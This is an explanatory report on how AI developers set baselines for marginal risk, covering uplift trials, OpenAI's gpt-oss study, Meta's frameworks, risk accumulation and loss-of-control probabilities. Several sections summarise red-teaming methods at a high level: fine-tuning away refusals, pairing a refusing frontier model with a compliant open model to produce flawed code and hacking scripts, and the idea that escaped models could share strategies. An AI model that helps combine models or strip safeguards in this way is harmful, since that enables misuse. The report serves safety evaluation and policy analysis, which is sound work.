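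Both trials used "internet only" as the comparison, but what that includes now changes each year. Google began showing AI-written answers above its search results to all users in the United States in May 2024, so a control participant who uses a search engine today may get a language model's answer without asking for one. Language models also write more of the pages listed below that answer than they used to.

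Testing a new model against a newly recruited control group turns a fixed baseline into a rolling one, even if the policy stays the same. In the laboratory example, 10 amateurs out of 100 succeed with the tools of 2023 and 40 succeed with the new model. Suppose a tester recruits a new control group of 100 this year and 20 succeed, because search results now contain better advice. The measured uplift falls from 30 additional successes to 20, and from four times the control group's success rate to twice that rate. If the threshold were 25 additional successes over 2023, the developer would wrongly conclude that the model had not crossed it.

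The participants change too. A student who began a four-year biology degree in autumn 2022 has had ChatGPT for almost all of it. If she joins a control group as a person with "basic training", blocking AI on her laptop can't remove what she has already learned from it. That knowledge may reduce the measured uplift. Her habit of asking chatbots could also increase it, because she may be worse at searching the literature than a student in 2021 was, and better at getting useful answers from the new model.

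Another problem with a 2023 baseline is that it includes AI models that are becoming unavailable. OpenAI removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT in April 2025, so an outside researcher may no longer be able to give a control group the best chatbot of 2023.

### Ways to restore the old baseline

A tester can block AI tools for the control group with a filtered network, a browser that hides AI answers, and recordings of participants' screens. This is manageable for two days in a supervised room, but much harder for weeks, when participants go home every evening with their phones. Suppose that 20 of the 100 controls in the laboratory example secretly use the new model and succeed as often as the group given the model. The control group then has 16 successes instead of 10, and the measured uplift falls from 4 times to 2.5 times.

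Even if a trial completely blocked the control group's access to AI, it would not reproduce Anthropic's 2023 baseline. People without any AI resemble the novices of 2021 more than those of 2023, who could use GPT-4. The control group would be too weak, so the trial would overstate uplift over 2023 by however much the 2023 models helped.

Testing archived models would correct this. Meta's open-weight models from 2023 are still available to download, but the best models of that year were closed, and only their developers can make them available again. Anthropic announced in November 2025 that it would keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, which would in principle make such tests possible.

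However, people may get more from an old model today than when it was released, because they have learned better ways to prompt language models and connect them to other software. For this reason, OpenAI treats any single test of a model as a lower bound on its capability. A control group that uses today's techniques with a 2023 model will probably do better than anyone did in 2023. To prevent this, testers have to decide what a typical user knew in 2023 and teach participants to work that way. They also cannot easily recreate the 2023 internet, because archives hold many of its pages but not the search engine that ranked them.

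Researchers can also run the control group once and reuse its results. This avoids contamination by later AI and saves paying for new participants. But the comparison is no longer randomised, so the old and new groups may differ in age, training or pay. The task also has to stay secret for years. New graders may be stricter than the old ones, although they can re-mark the original answers if someone has kept them.

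Any error in a stored result also carries over into every later comparison. If Hong and colleagues' control group became the permanent baseline, its five successes out of 76 would be compatible with a true success rate between about 3% and 15%. Suppose 20% of novices completed the same sequence with a future model. The uplift could then be anywhere from 1.4 times to seven times, however large the new trial was. A developer that plans to reuse a control group therefore has reason to make it much larger than a single trial would need.

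Small differences in test conditions can also distort comparisons with stored scores. In October 2026, OpenAI corrected a biology score for GPT-6 Astra from 61.6% to 59.2%, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). The evaluator, SecureBio, had given Astra web search but tested the comparison models without it.

### A pass mark in place of a control group

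Most models never go through a trial with people. OpenAI runs automated tests on every model that its framework covers. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a capability level. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can then ask for a "deep dive", which may include a laboratory study. OpenAI says it releases models too often to rely on slower methods alone.

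One example is GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model that OpenAI released to approved organisations in October 2026. In one test of knowledge relevant to biological risk, the indicative threshold for High was 80%. The model answered 78.3% of the questions correctly and refused 9.4%. OpenAI also calculated a score of 85.0% by counting refusals as correct answers, to allow for knowledge that safety training might hide. Infobae reported that, with this adjustment, the model passed the threshold on three of four evaluations and OpenAI kept it at High.

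This test uses a pass mark instead of a control group with the tools of 2021. Unlike a control group's performance, the pass mark does not change as search engines improve. But it is a fixed baseline only to the extent that a score of 80% corresponds to meaningful help for a novice who would otherwise have had 2021's tools. Checking this requires a trial with people, including a control group whose tools still resemble those of 2021. OpenAI cautions that the tests measure specific capabilities and do not fully examine a model's ability to cause biological harm.

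## Measuring a new model against the best one available

A rolling baseline saves a developer from having to recreate the tools of 2021 or 2023. More importantly, it measures what the developer's decision can change.

### The case for a rolling baseline

A company can decide whether to release its new model, but its rivals' models are on the market either way. In the laboratory example, withholding the new model would prevent only two of the 40 successes, because 38 amateurs would succeed with last month's best public model.

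The same reasoning applies to safeguards. A refusal protects the public only if the person asking cannot get the answer from another model. If they can, the refusal still hinders students, doctors and vaccine researchers who ask similar questions for good reasons. The company also spends staff time on the safeguard that could go towards a danger where its model is more capable than the others.

The Frontier Model Forum objects that a fixed baseline could handicap a developer while others proceed with weaker safeguards, and that threats change over time for reasons unrelated to AI. For example, if laboratory equipment becomes cheaper and easier to use, a developer that compares today's amateurs with those of 2023 would credit its model with successes that came from the equipment. A rolling comparison avoids this error because both groups have today's equipment.

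The argument is weaker when someone other than the company is deciding. A company cannot withdraw its rivals' models, but a government might be able to restrict every closed model and so also prevent many of the 38 successes. The rolling baseline would therefore understate what the government could achieve.

The world without the new model also keeps changing. Suppose an open-weight release would lead to one extra attack a year, but another developer will release an equivalent model in four months anyway. The release then adds about a third of an attack in total. A company that reasons this way has to be right about its rivals' plans, and its own release may cause those rivals to release their models sooner.

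### Comparing the models fairly

The developer first chooses which models to compare with the new one. Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, for example, the company tests the new model alongside a "reference class" of its own and other companies' models. It looks for models with similar capabilities, computing requirements and planned deployment. A developer that wants to know what attackers can already do should also include the existing model that helps them most, even if it does not resemble the new one.

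The developer then tests all the models in the same way. In their MARIA framework, Chen and colleagues tell evaluators to use identical inputs and configurations. When the test concerns dangerous capabilities, the testers should also put the same effort into drawing out each model's full abilities. Suppose two models would each score 50 as released and 60 after special training. If the developer trains only one of them, that model will score 10 points higher than the other, even though the two are equally capable.

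Subtracting the scores is simple for one test, but a new model often leads on some tests and trails on others. Under the MARIA rule, one system dominates another only if it is no worse on any chosen measure and better on at least one. If neither dominates the other, the two are incomparable. A developer could instead compare the new model's score on each test with the highest existing score, even when those highest scores come from different models. This makes the new model's advance look smaller, which is reasonable if attackers can switch between models as they work.

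Finally, the developer judges whether the difference matters. A gain of three points may be noise, or it may matter because it comes at the step where most attackers fail. If the developer has not decided beforehand how large an increase would change its plans, it can easily call any result small.

### OpenAI's gpt-oss study

In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company tested what attackers could do with the larger one. OpenAI would have no effective way to intervene after the release, so the researchers gave comparison with existing technology more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases.

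The researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain an existing model but not build one like gpt-oss from scratch. They then retrained gpt-oss as this attacker would, which they call malicious fine-tuning. They rewarded the model for complying with dangerous requests until it almost never refused, and trained separate versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. On one set of long questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. The retrained version beat the experts' score of about 20%, a capability that testing only the released model would have missed.

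For biology, the researchers compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models from Chinese developers (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's own closed model o3. They used a version of o3 that does not refuse, as an upper limit on what attackers could get by tricking the public version. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the High threshold in its safety framework, so a model that performed worse than o3 was probably below it too.

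| Biology test | Retrained gpt-oss compared with the open-weight models | Compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical know-how that is rarely written down | About level with Kimi K2 | One point higher |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 | Lower |
| Long questions about biological threats | No clear difference from any of the three | Lower |
| Fixing errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | Clearly higher | Lower |

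SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the retrained gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. The other two open-weight models came out too late for these tests.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss added minimal marginal risk over existing open-weight models. The main evidence against this is gpt-oss's clear lead on a test of unpublished laboratory procedures. Experts wrote the questions from work that cannot be found online, so the models were unlikely to have memorised the answers. But the test had only 52 questions, and the researchers did not retrain the other models or give them the same tools. They acknowledge that they therefore underestimated what attackers could do with those models. Equal treatment would probably have made the gaps smaller, which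 supports their conclusion.

The cybersecurity results were less informative about marginal risk. The researchers trained gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a system to find hidden text. They then tested it on professional-level challenges, where it improved only slightly and remained below o3. They estimated that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of them. In simulated computer networks, which are closer to a real attack, every model scored zero unless it received hints. A test this hard can show that all the models are weak, but not which is strongest. The study compared gpt-oss only with o3, so it did not measure whether gpt-oss was better at cyberattacks than the open-weight models already available.

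### The part the comparison played in the release

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company considered two questions beyond its usual tests. The first was whether attackers could bring the model up to the High threshold in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the evidence and concluded that they could not. The second was whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. OpenAI concluded that it would not, because an existing open model already came close on most tests.

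The High threshold for biology is defined relative to the tools of 2021, so OpenAI in effect used a fixed baseline to judge whether the model was above High and a rolling one to judge whether it was better than existing open-weight models. Both answers favoured release, and Wallace and colleagues report that the results contributed to the decision. The case therefore does not show what OpenAI would have done if the model had been above High but no better than existing open-weight models.

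The baseline also changed during the study. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, then added Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 when they were released partway through. According to OpenAI, those two models were capable enough that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art. If OpenAI had finished the study before their release, the same model would have looked like a larger step. A developer can therefore reduce its measured marginal risk by waiting a few weeks for others to release first.

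Outside reviewers, including METR and SecureBio, made 22 recommendations about the method, and OpenAI acted on 11 of them. Wallace and colleagues also advise developers to consider absolute risk, because risk could reach dangerous levels over a series of open-weight releases even if no single release raises it much.

### Meta's releases in 2026

Meta used similar reasoning when it added a slower, more thorough mode to its closed model Muse Spark. In this mode, called Contemplating, several AI agents work on a problem together. Meta reran its safety tests and left the model's risk classification unchanged because, according to its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report*, the new mode "does not introduce qualitatively new risk vectors".

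The baseline here is Meta's own previous model, so the conclusion depends on whether Meta classified that model correctly. "Qualitatively new" is also a demanding test, because a mode that made an existing kind of attack twice as likely to succeed would add a great deal of risk but no new kind of risk. Meta acknowledges that Contemplating may amplify existing capabilities. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* compares the original Muse Spark with both the company's risk thresholds and model families of similar capability.

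How much progress a new model appears to make depends heavily on the model it is compared with. Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model that Meta released in August 2026, scores 35 on an index of general capability, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026). That is 21 points above Meta's last open-weight model, but three below Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.6 27B and 22 below Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.2. Like Muse Spark in April, Muse Glimmer improved greatly on Meta's earlier model but did not surpass the best models already available, in this case the open-weight ones.

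### Which models count as available

A rolling baseline should include what attackers can actually use, which depends on the attacker and on how each developer distributes its models.

Open-weight models have the strongest claim to be included, though not everyone can run them. OpenAI designed gpt-oss-120b to fit on a single 80-gigabyte graphics chip and gpt-oss-20b to run with 16 gigabytes of memory, while Kimi K2, with about a trillion parameters, needs far more hardware. A new model that only matches Kimi K2's scores could still add risk if it runs on cheaper machines, because more people could use the same capability. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison of scores leaves out such factors.

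A closed model that anyone can use online is only partly available, because its safeguards block some of the help it could give. In a variation on the laboratory example, suppose that 40 of 100 amateurs would succeed with a closed model without safeguards, but only 15 with the public version. An open-weight model of the same capability would add 25 successes, because attackers can remove its safeguards. A developer that compared it with the unprotected closed model would find no increase. OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with an unrestricted o3 has this weakness as a measure of marginal risk, although it was a sensible way to check whether gpt-oss was below the High threshold.

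Some developers give a model only to approved organisations, as OpenAI did with its biology model GPT-Rosalind-6. Such a model belongs in the baseline for threats from inside those organisations, but not for threats from amateurs without access. Access does not always stay restricted. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but someone soon posted them online.

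A stolen model is available to the thief. If a government's hackers copy the weights and keep them secret, the baseline rises for that government and stays the same for everyone else. If they publish the weights, the model becomes as available as an open-weight one. The developer may not know which has happened, or even that the weights were stolen.

### How far open-weight models lag behind

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that the gap was four to seven months on cybersecurity tasks.

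Suppose a company releases a new closed model to approved organisations in January and to the public in March, and open-weight models catch up at these rates after the public release.

| Models that the baseline includes | When the new level of capability enters the baseline |
|---|---|
| All models, including those with restricted access | January |
| Models open to the public | March |
| Open-weight models only, for general capability | About July |
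| Open-weight models only, for cybersecurity | Between July and October |

If a rival released an equally capable model in April, that model would add nothing to a baseline that includes all public models. Measured against open-weight models only, it would be about three months ahead in general capability and up to six months ahead in cybersecurity.

If the lag stays the same, both baselines rise at the same rate, but the open-weight baseline stays lower. At the recent pace of about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, a four-month lag equals nearly 5 points. No record-setting model in Epoch's September table had beaten the previous record by that much since o1 in December 2024. The choice of which models to include in the baseline can therefore affect the measured increase more than the new model's advance over the previous record does.

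These lags are averages over many tasks, so an open-weight model could be closer to the frontier in biology than in programming, or further from it. The gap can also close suddenly if a developer publishes a leading model's weights or someone steals and leaks them.

### What a company must establish about a rival

A developer that bases its safeguards on a competitor's has to know a good deal about that competitor. Some frameworks include provisions that let a company relax its safeguards when a rival's are weaker. The company must establish that the rival's model has crossed the capability threshold, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own would not meaningfully raise the total risk. Williams and colleagues examined these provisions and found that the frameworks do not explain how companies would do any of this.

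The first danger is that the company overestimates the rival's capability. Developers find it hard to judge even their own models, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4, and they know less about a rival's. The company may have to rely on the rival's published results, which can be incomplete, exaggerated, or based on tests that differ from its own.

The company may also underestimate the rival's safeguards, because rivals keep some of them secret for commercial or security reasons and others do not show in a model's answers. A tester who asks a rival's chatbot ten dangerous questions and gets useful answers to three might conclude that the safeguards are weak, without knowing that the rival bans accounts that keep asking such questions. Two companies can also achieve the same protection by different methods, and Williams and colleagues doubt that companies have rigorous ways to measure how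 well even their own safeguards work.

Both errors make relaxing safeguards look safer than it is, and a company under competitive pressure has a reason not to look for them. In the gpt-oss study, the main error had the opposite effect, because OpenAI underestimated its rivals' models, which made its own model look riskier by comparison.

These problems are smaller when the rival's model is open-weight, because testers can download it, retrain it and measure how easily they can remove its safeguards. Companies can also agree to test each other's closed models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025, but such tests are limited by the access and information that the rival agrees to share.

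Even if a company judges both the capability and the safeguards correctly, it still has to decide what counts as a "meaningful" rise in total risk. Whether that risk would stay level depends on how attackers choose and combine models.

### Meta's "uniquely enable" test

Meta's original framework, published in February 2025, used the most demanding rolling comparison. Meta based its thresholds on how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Williams and colleagues report that a model reached the Critical level only if the scenario "would not occur without this particular model".

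Under a literal reading, hardly any model would meet this condition once a similar model was available. If two models could each guide a group through an attack, neither would be essential, because the group could use the other. The condition also doesn't account for how likely the attack is to succeed. In the laboratory example, 38 of 100 amateurs succeed with last month's model. A new model that raised this number to 95 would not uniquely enable the procedure, because some amateurs could already complete it with the older model.

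Meta has since replaced most of this test. When it launched Muse Spark in April 2026, it said it had evaluated the model under an updated framework (Fortune, 2026). Under that framework, a model reaches the High level if its deployment could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophic scenario, and Meta will then deploy it only with safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. The phrase "uniquely enable" remains in one part of the Critical threshold, which covers risks that Meta cannot mitigate in the planned deployment.

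Meta also changed the comparison that decides which dangers its framework covers. The framework includes only "net new" outcomes, which the Frontier Model Forum described in June 2025 as those people could not achieve with existing tools, including other frontier models. Meta now defines them as outcomes that people cannot achieve without general-purpose AI. Two of its cybersecurity scenarios likewise concern attacks that become much cheaper or faster than they would be without frontier AI. The baseline is now today's world without the AI, rather than a past year or the latest model, so a rival's release no longer removes a danger from the framework.

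## When small increases add up

Total risk can keep growing even when every release stays below a rolling threshold, but only if each release adds to what earlier models already made possible. In June 2025 the Frontier Model Forum called this growth "risk creep". It added that an irresponsible developer could move the baseline for every developer by releasing a dangerous model. The Forum described risk creep as a possibility and did not estimate how fast it might happen.

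Williams and colleagues describe a similar process, which they call a "boiling frog" dynamic. Companies relax their safeguards one after another, and each may reasonably judge that it adds little to the total risk. In the Forum's account, by contrast, new models add risk even if protections stay the same. Both accounts hold only if the small increases add up, which depends on the kind of harm.

### Why testing models one at a time isn't enough

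Suppose that model A and model B are equally capable. In the laboratory example, 10 of 100 amateurs succeed with the tools of 2023, and 38 succeed with either model. Each model therefore adds 28 successes if the other doesn't exist. The risk that B adds once A is available is

(risk with both models) − (risk with A alone)

If B helps the same 28 people as A, it adds nothing, because they would have succeeded with A. If it helps 28 different people, the total rises to 66. The total could be higher if some people fail with either model alone but succeed by using both.

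A tester who gives A to one group and B to another would see 38 successes in each group, whichever of these is true. The tester could therefore conclude that B adds no risk and be wrong by 28 successes or more. To find out which is true, the tester needs a third group with access to both models.

### Misuse

Imagine that one company's model would already help a terrorist develop a biological weapon. A second company has an equally capable model with stronger safeguards, and wonders whether it could relax them without raising the total risk. Williams and colleagues argue that the risk would stay level only if three conditions hold:

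- attackers know about the riskier model
- they can switch to it cheaply
- they gain nothing from using the two models together.

Williams and colleagues consider the conditions about awareness and switching questionable, and the one about combining models unlikely to hold.

Awareness matters because attackers don't read every model's test results. Suppose that only 50 of the 100 amateurs know that a little-known model will help them. At the rates above, 19 of those 50 succeed. The other 50 rely on the tools of 2023, and five of them succeed, for a total of 24. A famous company then relaxes the safeguards on its equally capable model, and all 100 amateurs find out. Now 38 succeed, which is 14 more than before, even though the same capability was already on the market.

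Switching costs have the same effect. An attacker may know that an open-weight model would help but lack the hardware or skill to run it. Williams and colleagues think these costs are usually low, but note that moving from a closed model to an open one can be relatively difficult. If an attacker already uses the second company's model, relaxing its safeguards saves them the trouble of switching.

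A new model can add risk even if its safeguards are as strong as those of existing models, because it gives attackers another chance. Suppose each of five companies' safeguards would stop a particular attacker 90% of the time. If the safeguards fail independently, the attacker has a 41% chance of getting past at least one (1 − 0.9⁵). If all five have the same weaknesses, the chance stays at 10%. Similarly, banning a user achieves less when the user can open an account with any of the other four companies.

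### Combining models

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that attackers can gain from using models together. It paired capable models that refuse harmful requests with weaker open-weight models that usually comply, so an attacker could use each model for the part of a task that suited it.

One experiment used 300 tasks that each required writing a program that did its job but contained a deliberate security flaw. The table shows the success rates for three open-weight models, alone and with Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's most capable model.

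| Open-weight model | Success rate alone | Claude 3 Opus alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 3.3% | 0% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 0% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 0% | 31.3% |

Access to Claude 3 Opus raised the success rate by 39 percentage points for an attacker who already had Llama 2 70B, the largest gain in the experiment. Claude 3 Opus never succeeded alone, so it would have appeared to add no risk if tested in isolation. The gain varied greatly from model to model, and the six points for Mixtral could be chance.

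In a second experiment, with 130 tasks that involved writing hacking scripts, Mixtral alone succeeded on 10.8%, Claude 3 Opus alone on 1.5%, and the two together on 21.5%. The combined rate is higher than the sum of the individual rates, so together the models completed some tasks that neither completed alone.

Jones and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. A language model wrote the tasks and another graded the answers. The researchers did not try very hard to get around the stronger models' refusals, and an attacker who succeeded might not have needed a second model. The success rates measure code, not damage to anyone's computer. All the models are now old. Jones and colleagues expected the problem to get worse as models improved, because success rates generally rose when they replaced either model with a better one.

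Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* that attackers could use a safeguarded model to close about 40% of the capability gap in hazardous chemistry between an open-weight model and an unrestricted frontier model.

Given these results, a developer that finds its new model no better than its rivals' has not ruled out that the model adds risk when combined with one of them. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, since 10 models form 45 pairs and 20 models form 190. A model that the developer has judged safe may also add risk after release, if a later model combines well with it. Jones and colleagues therefore recommend that developers keep reassessing a model for as long as it is in use.

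### Accidents

Some harms happen without an attacker. Williams and colleagues give the examples of a chatbot that offers bad health advice, assists a suicide attempt or worsens a user's mental illness. The total amount of such harm depends on how many people use these models and how often something goes wrong.

Suppose a chatbot seriously harms one in a million users each month. With 10 million users, it harms 10 people a month. A rival then releases a chatbot with the same rate of harm. If it attracts 10 million people who did not use a chatbot before, the total doubles to 20. If it only takes users from the first company, the total stays at 10.

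Comparing the two chatbots would show no difference in either case, because they are equally dangerous per user. Even a safer chatbot can raise the total harm. One that causes harm half as often but attracts three times as many new users would harm 15 people a month, compared with the first chatbot's 10. The total could also fall if the new users previously took advice from a worse source.

The argument that a rival has already released an equally dangerous model is much weaker for accidents than for misuse. A terrorist needs only one model that works, but a second unsafe chatbot can harm people who would never have used the first. However, safety frameworks don't cover most of these accidents.

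### Loss of control

Loss of control is in some ways more like an accident than like misuse, because every additional model is another system that could escape human control. Williams and colleagues give the example of a model with a 1% chance of causing such an event, and note that two such models could double the probability. If the two failures are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.99² = 1.99%

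The chance that at least one of the two models fails is slightly less than 2%, because adding their probabilities double-counts the 0.01% chance that both fail.

However, failures of AI models are unlikely to be fully independent. Developers use similar training methods and data, so a flaw that affects one model may affect the others. The table shows how much this matters when each model still has a 1% chance of failing.

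| How the failures are related | At least one model fails | Both models fail |
|---|---|---|
| They never happen together | 2% | 0% |
| They are independent | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Half of each model's failures coincide with the other's | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| They always happen together | 1% | 1% |

If each model has a 1% chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure is 9.6% with ten models and 63% with a hundred, although no single model adds more than one percentage point. The chance stays at 1% for any number of models that always fail together. A developer that wants to claim that its model adds almost no risk would therefore need evidence that the model would fail only when existing ones did.

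Correlation between models' failures lowers the chance that at least one fails, but raises the chance that they fail together. Two models that always fail together are 100 times as likely to both escape control as two independent ones. Williams and colleagues suggest that escaped models might amplify each other's harmful behaviour, or exchange code and strategies. If two escaped models would do far more damage than one, correlated failures could cause more expected harm than independent ones.

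### When the total risk is already high

When three developers create small, independent risks of equal size, each is responsible for about a third of the total. If each has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 2.97%, and removing any one developer lowers it by 0.98 percentage points.

It can be badly wrong when the risks are large. Suppose three developers each have an independent 80% chance of building an AI system powerful enough to kill everyone. Each also has a 10% chance of aligning its system, meaning it reliably avoids doing so. The developers are equally likely to build one first, and the first system determines the outcome because, if aligned, it prevents the others from causing a catastrophe.

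With n developers, the chance that at least one builds such a system is 1 − 0.2ⁿ. Multiplying this by the 90% chance that the first system is not aligned gives the risk of catastrophe.

| Developers | At least one builds the system | Risk of catastrophe | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

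The third developer adds only 2.88 percentage points to a total of 89.28%. It could truthfully say that stopping would make little difference, because in most cases where it would cause the catastrophe, one of the others would cause it anyway.

All three developers could say the same thing, because each adds 2.88 points when measured against a world that contains the other two. These increases sum to 8.64 points, so no developer would count the remaining 80-plus points of risk as its own. The last column of the table sums to 89.28 only because its first increase is measured against a world without the other developers. If all three use a baseline that includes their rivals, none of them measures that first increase.

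Williams and colleagues describe a similar problem in law. In their example, a worker is exposed to asbestos at five mines, and exposure at any two would have been enough to cause cancer. Each mining company could argue that the worker would have become ill even without the exposure at its mine, so it contributed nothing. Some courts would still hold all the companies liable.

The three-developer calculation leaves out the possibility of the developers acting together. One developer stopping alone reduces the risk by 2.88 points, but if all three agreed to stop, that would remove the whole 89.28%.

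The calculation also keeps the chance of alignment at 10% however many developers there are. If a third developer made everyone hurry and this lowered the chance to 5%, the total risk would be 94.24%, and the third developer would have added 7.84 percentage points instead of 2.88. The result also depends on the first aligned system being able to stop all the others. If it could not, every system built would have to be aligned, and the risk with three developers would be almost 98%.

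The total would grow more slowly, however, if the developers tended to succeed or fail together at building the system. If their methods either all worked or all failed, with an 80% chance of working, the risk would be 72% with one developer or with three.

### Evidence that the total has risen

These calculations show when risk could accumulate, but it is harder to tell whether it has, because nobody measures total risk directly. The closest substitutes combine tests of what models can do with tests of how well they refuse harmful requests.

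Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, describes one such measure, from the organisation's platform for monitoring frontier AI risk. The platform's first report, for the third quarter of 2025, covered models from 15 leading developers. It gave each model a risk index in four areas and tracked the highest value any model had reached so far. Over one year, these maximums rose by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control.

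The increases did not simply follow capability. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low risk indices, while some less well-protected models scored much higher. In the Chinese model families DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax, the indices for cyberattacks, biology and chemistry rose early in the year and then fell. The maximum values did not fall in this way.

The maximum also misses some of the ways risk accumulates. It describes only the riskiest model, so it would not change if 20 more developers released models at the same level, if more people started using the models, or if two models were more dangerous together than alone. A 50% rise in the loss-of-control index also doesn't mean that a loss of control has become 50% more likely, because the index uses measures such as honesty as warning signs, and nobody knows how closely they track the probability of a catastrophe.

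In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it announced that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. This announcement accompanied a new version of the platform, so the rise may not be comparable with the percentages from 2025.

Risk can rise a long way before it crosses a fixed threshold. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) tested models ranging from 7 billion to 405 billion parameters and found none beyond its "red lines", the levels of risk it defined as intolerable. This July 2025 result is compatible with the increases in the platform's indices over the same period, because the two projects used different measures and an index can rise steadily without any model crossing a red line.

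The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on tests since November 2023, describes a similar rise in capability. Models went from completing apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks in 2023 to completing some expert-level tasks in 2025, and performance in some areas was doubling every eight months.

Stronger safeguards may offset part of this increase. The UK AI Security Institute tested two leading systems released six months apart and found that an expert took about 40 times as long to find a reliable way around the newer system's protections against biological misuse. But the expert eventually succeeded with both, and the institute warned that such progress was not universal. Better safeguards on a new closed model also don't restrict the open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

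A model can become more capable without causing more observed harm. One that completes an expert-level task in a test may never contribute to a real attack, because its users might lack a target, a motive or the other skills required. Conversely, a weak model can do a lot of harm if many criminals use it.

There is some evidence of actual misuse. The press release AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) summarises the second edition of an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The reviewers concluded that criminals actively use general-purpose AI in cyberattacks, and that underground marketplaces sell ready-made AI tools that reduce the skill an attack requires. (Williams and colleagues list the review's first edition, from 2025, among the works that helped marginal risk gain ground as a concept in AI.)

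Some criminals who used AI in their attacks would have attacked anyway with older tools, so the existence of AI-assisted attacks does not show how much harm AI has added. To estimate that harm, researchers would need to know how much damage attackers would have done without AI, and to account for attacks that defenders may have prevented by using AI.

The marketplaces also affect how much risk the next model adds. When sellers package a model into a tool and advertise it, more attackers know about it and fewer struggle to use it. This makes two of Williams and colleagues' conditions more realistic, and another equally capable model may add less risk than before. But it adds less only because the existing model already reaches more attackers, which means total risk has gone up.

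## Baselines for the pace of AI progress

Most of the thresholds discussed so far concern what a model could help someone do. Anthropic and OpenAI also have thresholds for how fast AI improves once AI systems do part of the research. OpenAI worries that a major acceleration could bring new capabilities and risks faster than its current oversight could identify them. Anthropic similarly worries that faster AI research could make every other danger in its policy develop very quickly.

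These thresholds need a baseline speed. On Epoch AI's index, a model's score is a level, and the number of points the record score rises by in a year is a speed. The earlier replay of the index compared levels. Progress at a steady speed never crosses a speed threshold, however high the level climbs, so a developer also needs thresholds for the level.

### Acceleration against a rolling baseline

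Suppose capability rises by 8 points in one year and the pace then grows by 30% annually, to 10.4, 13.5 and 17.6 points. A company that asks each year whether the pace has doubled since the previous year will always answer no, because each year's pace is only 1.3 times the last. By the fourth year, however, the pace is 2.2 times what it was in the first. A three-year rolling average doesn't solve this, because the fourth year's pace is only 1.65 times the average of the previous three years, and the ratio is the same in every later year.

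A rolling baseline also includes the effect the company is trying to detect. If AI systems did much of last year's research, last year's pace already includes their contribution. The company therefore has to measure from a period when AI contributed little, or estimate how fast research would have gone without AI.

Measuring progress against an earlier period has its own weakness, because progress can speed up for ordinary reasons. A company that buys more chips and hires more researchers may double its old pace without any help from AI.

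### Anthropic's definitions from 2024 to 2026

Anthropic introduced its speed threshold in October 2024, in version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy measured progress in "effective compute", which combines the computing power used to train a model with improvements in method that make better use of that power. The threshold was met if effective compute grew, or was projected to grow, as much in one year as it had in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024. It applied to the world's most capable model, whoever built it.

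Anthropic estimated that in an average year of that period, computing power grew 4.2 times, better algorithms were worth another 2.8 times, and improvements made after the main training were worth 3 times:

4.2 × 2.8 × 3 ≈ 35

Two such years multiply effective compute by 35 × 35, or about 1,200, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000. Doubling the speed therefore means squaring the yearly multiple, which also magnifies any error in the baseline. The figure of 3 was an informal estimate, and if the true figure was 2, the threshold would fall from about 1,200 to about 550.

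This test applied regardless of what had caused the acceleration. A company could in principle have crossed the threshold by buying chips, although it would have needed about 150 times the previous year's computing power if the other two factors had stayed the same. Anthropic still used this definition in May 2025.

In version 3.0, from February 2026, Anthropic removed the figures but kept the years, setting the threshold at a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year".

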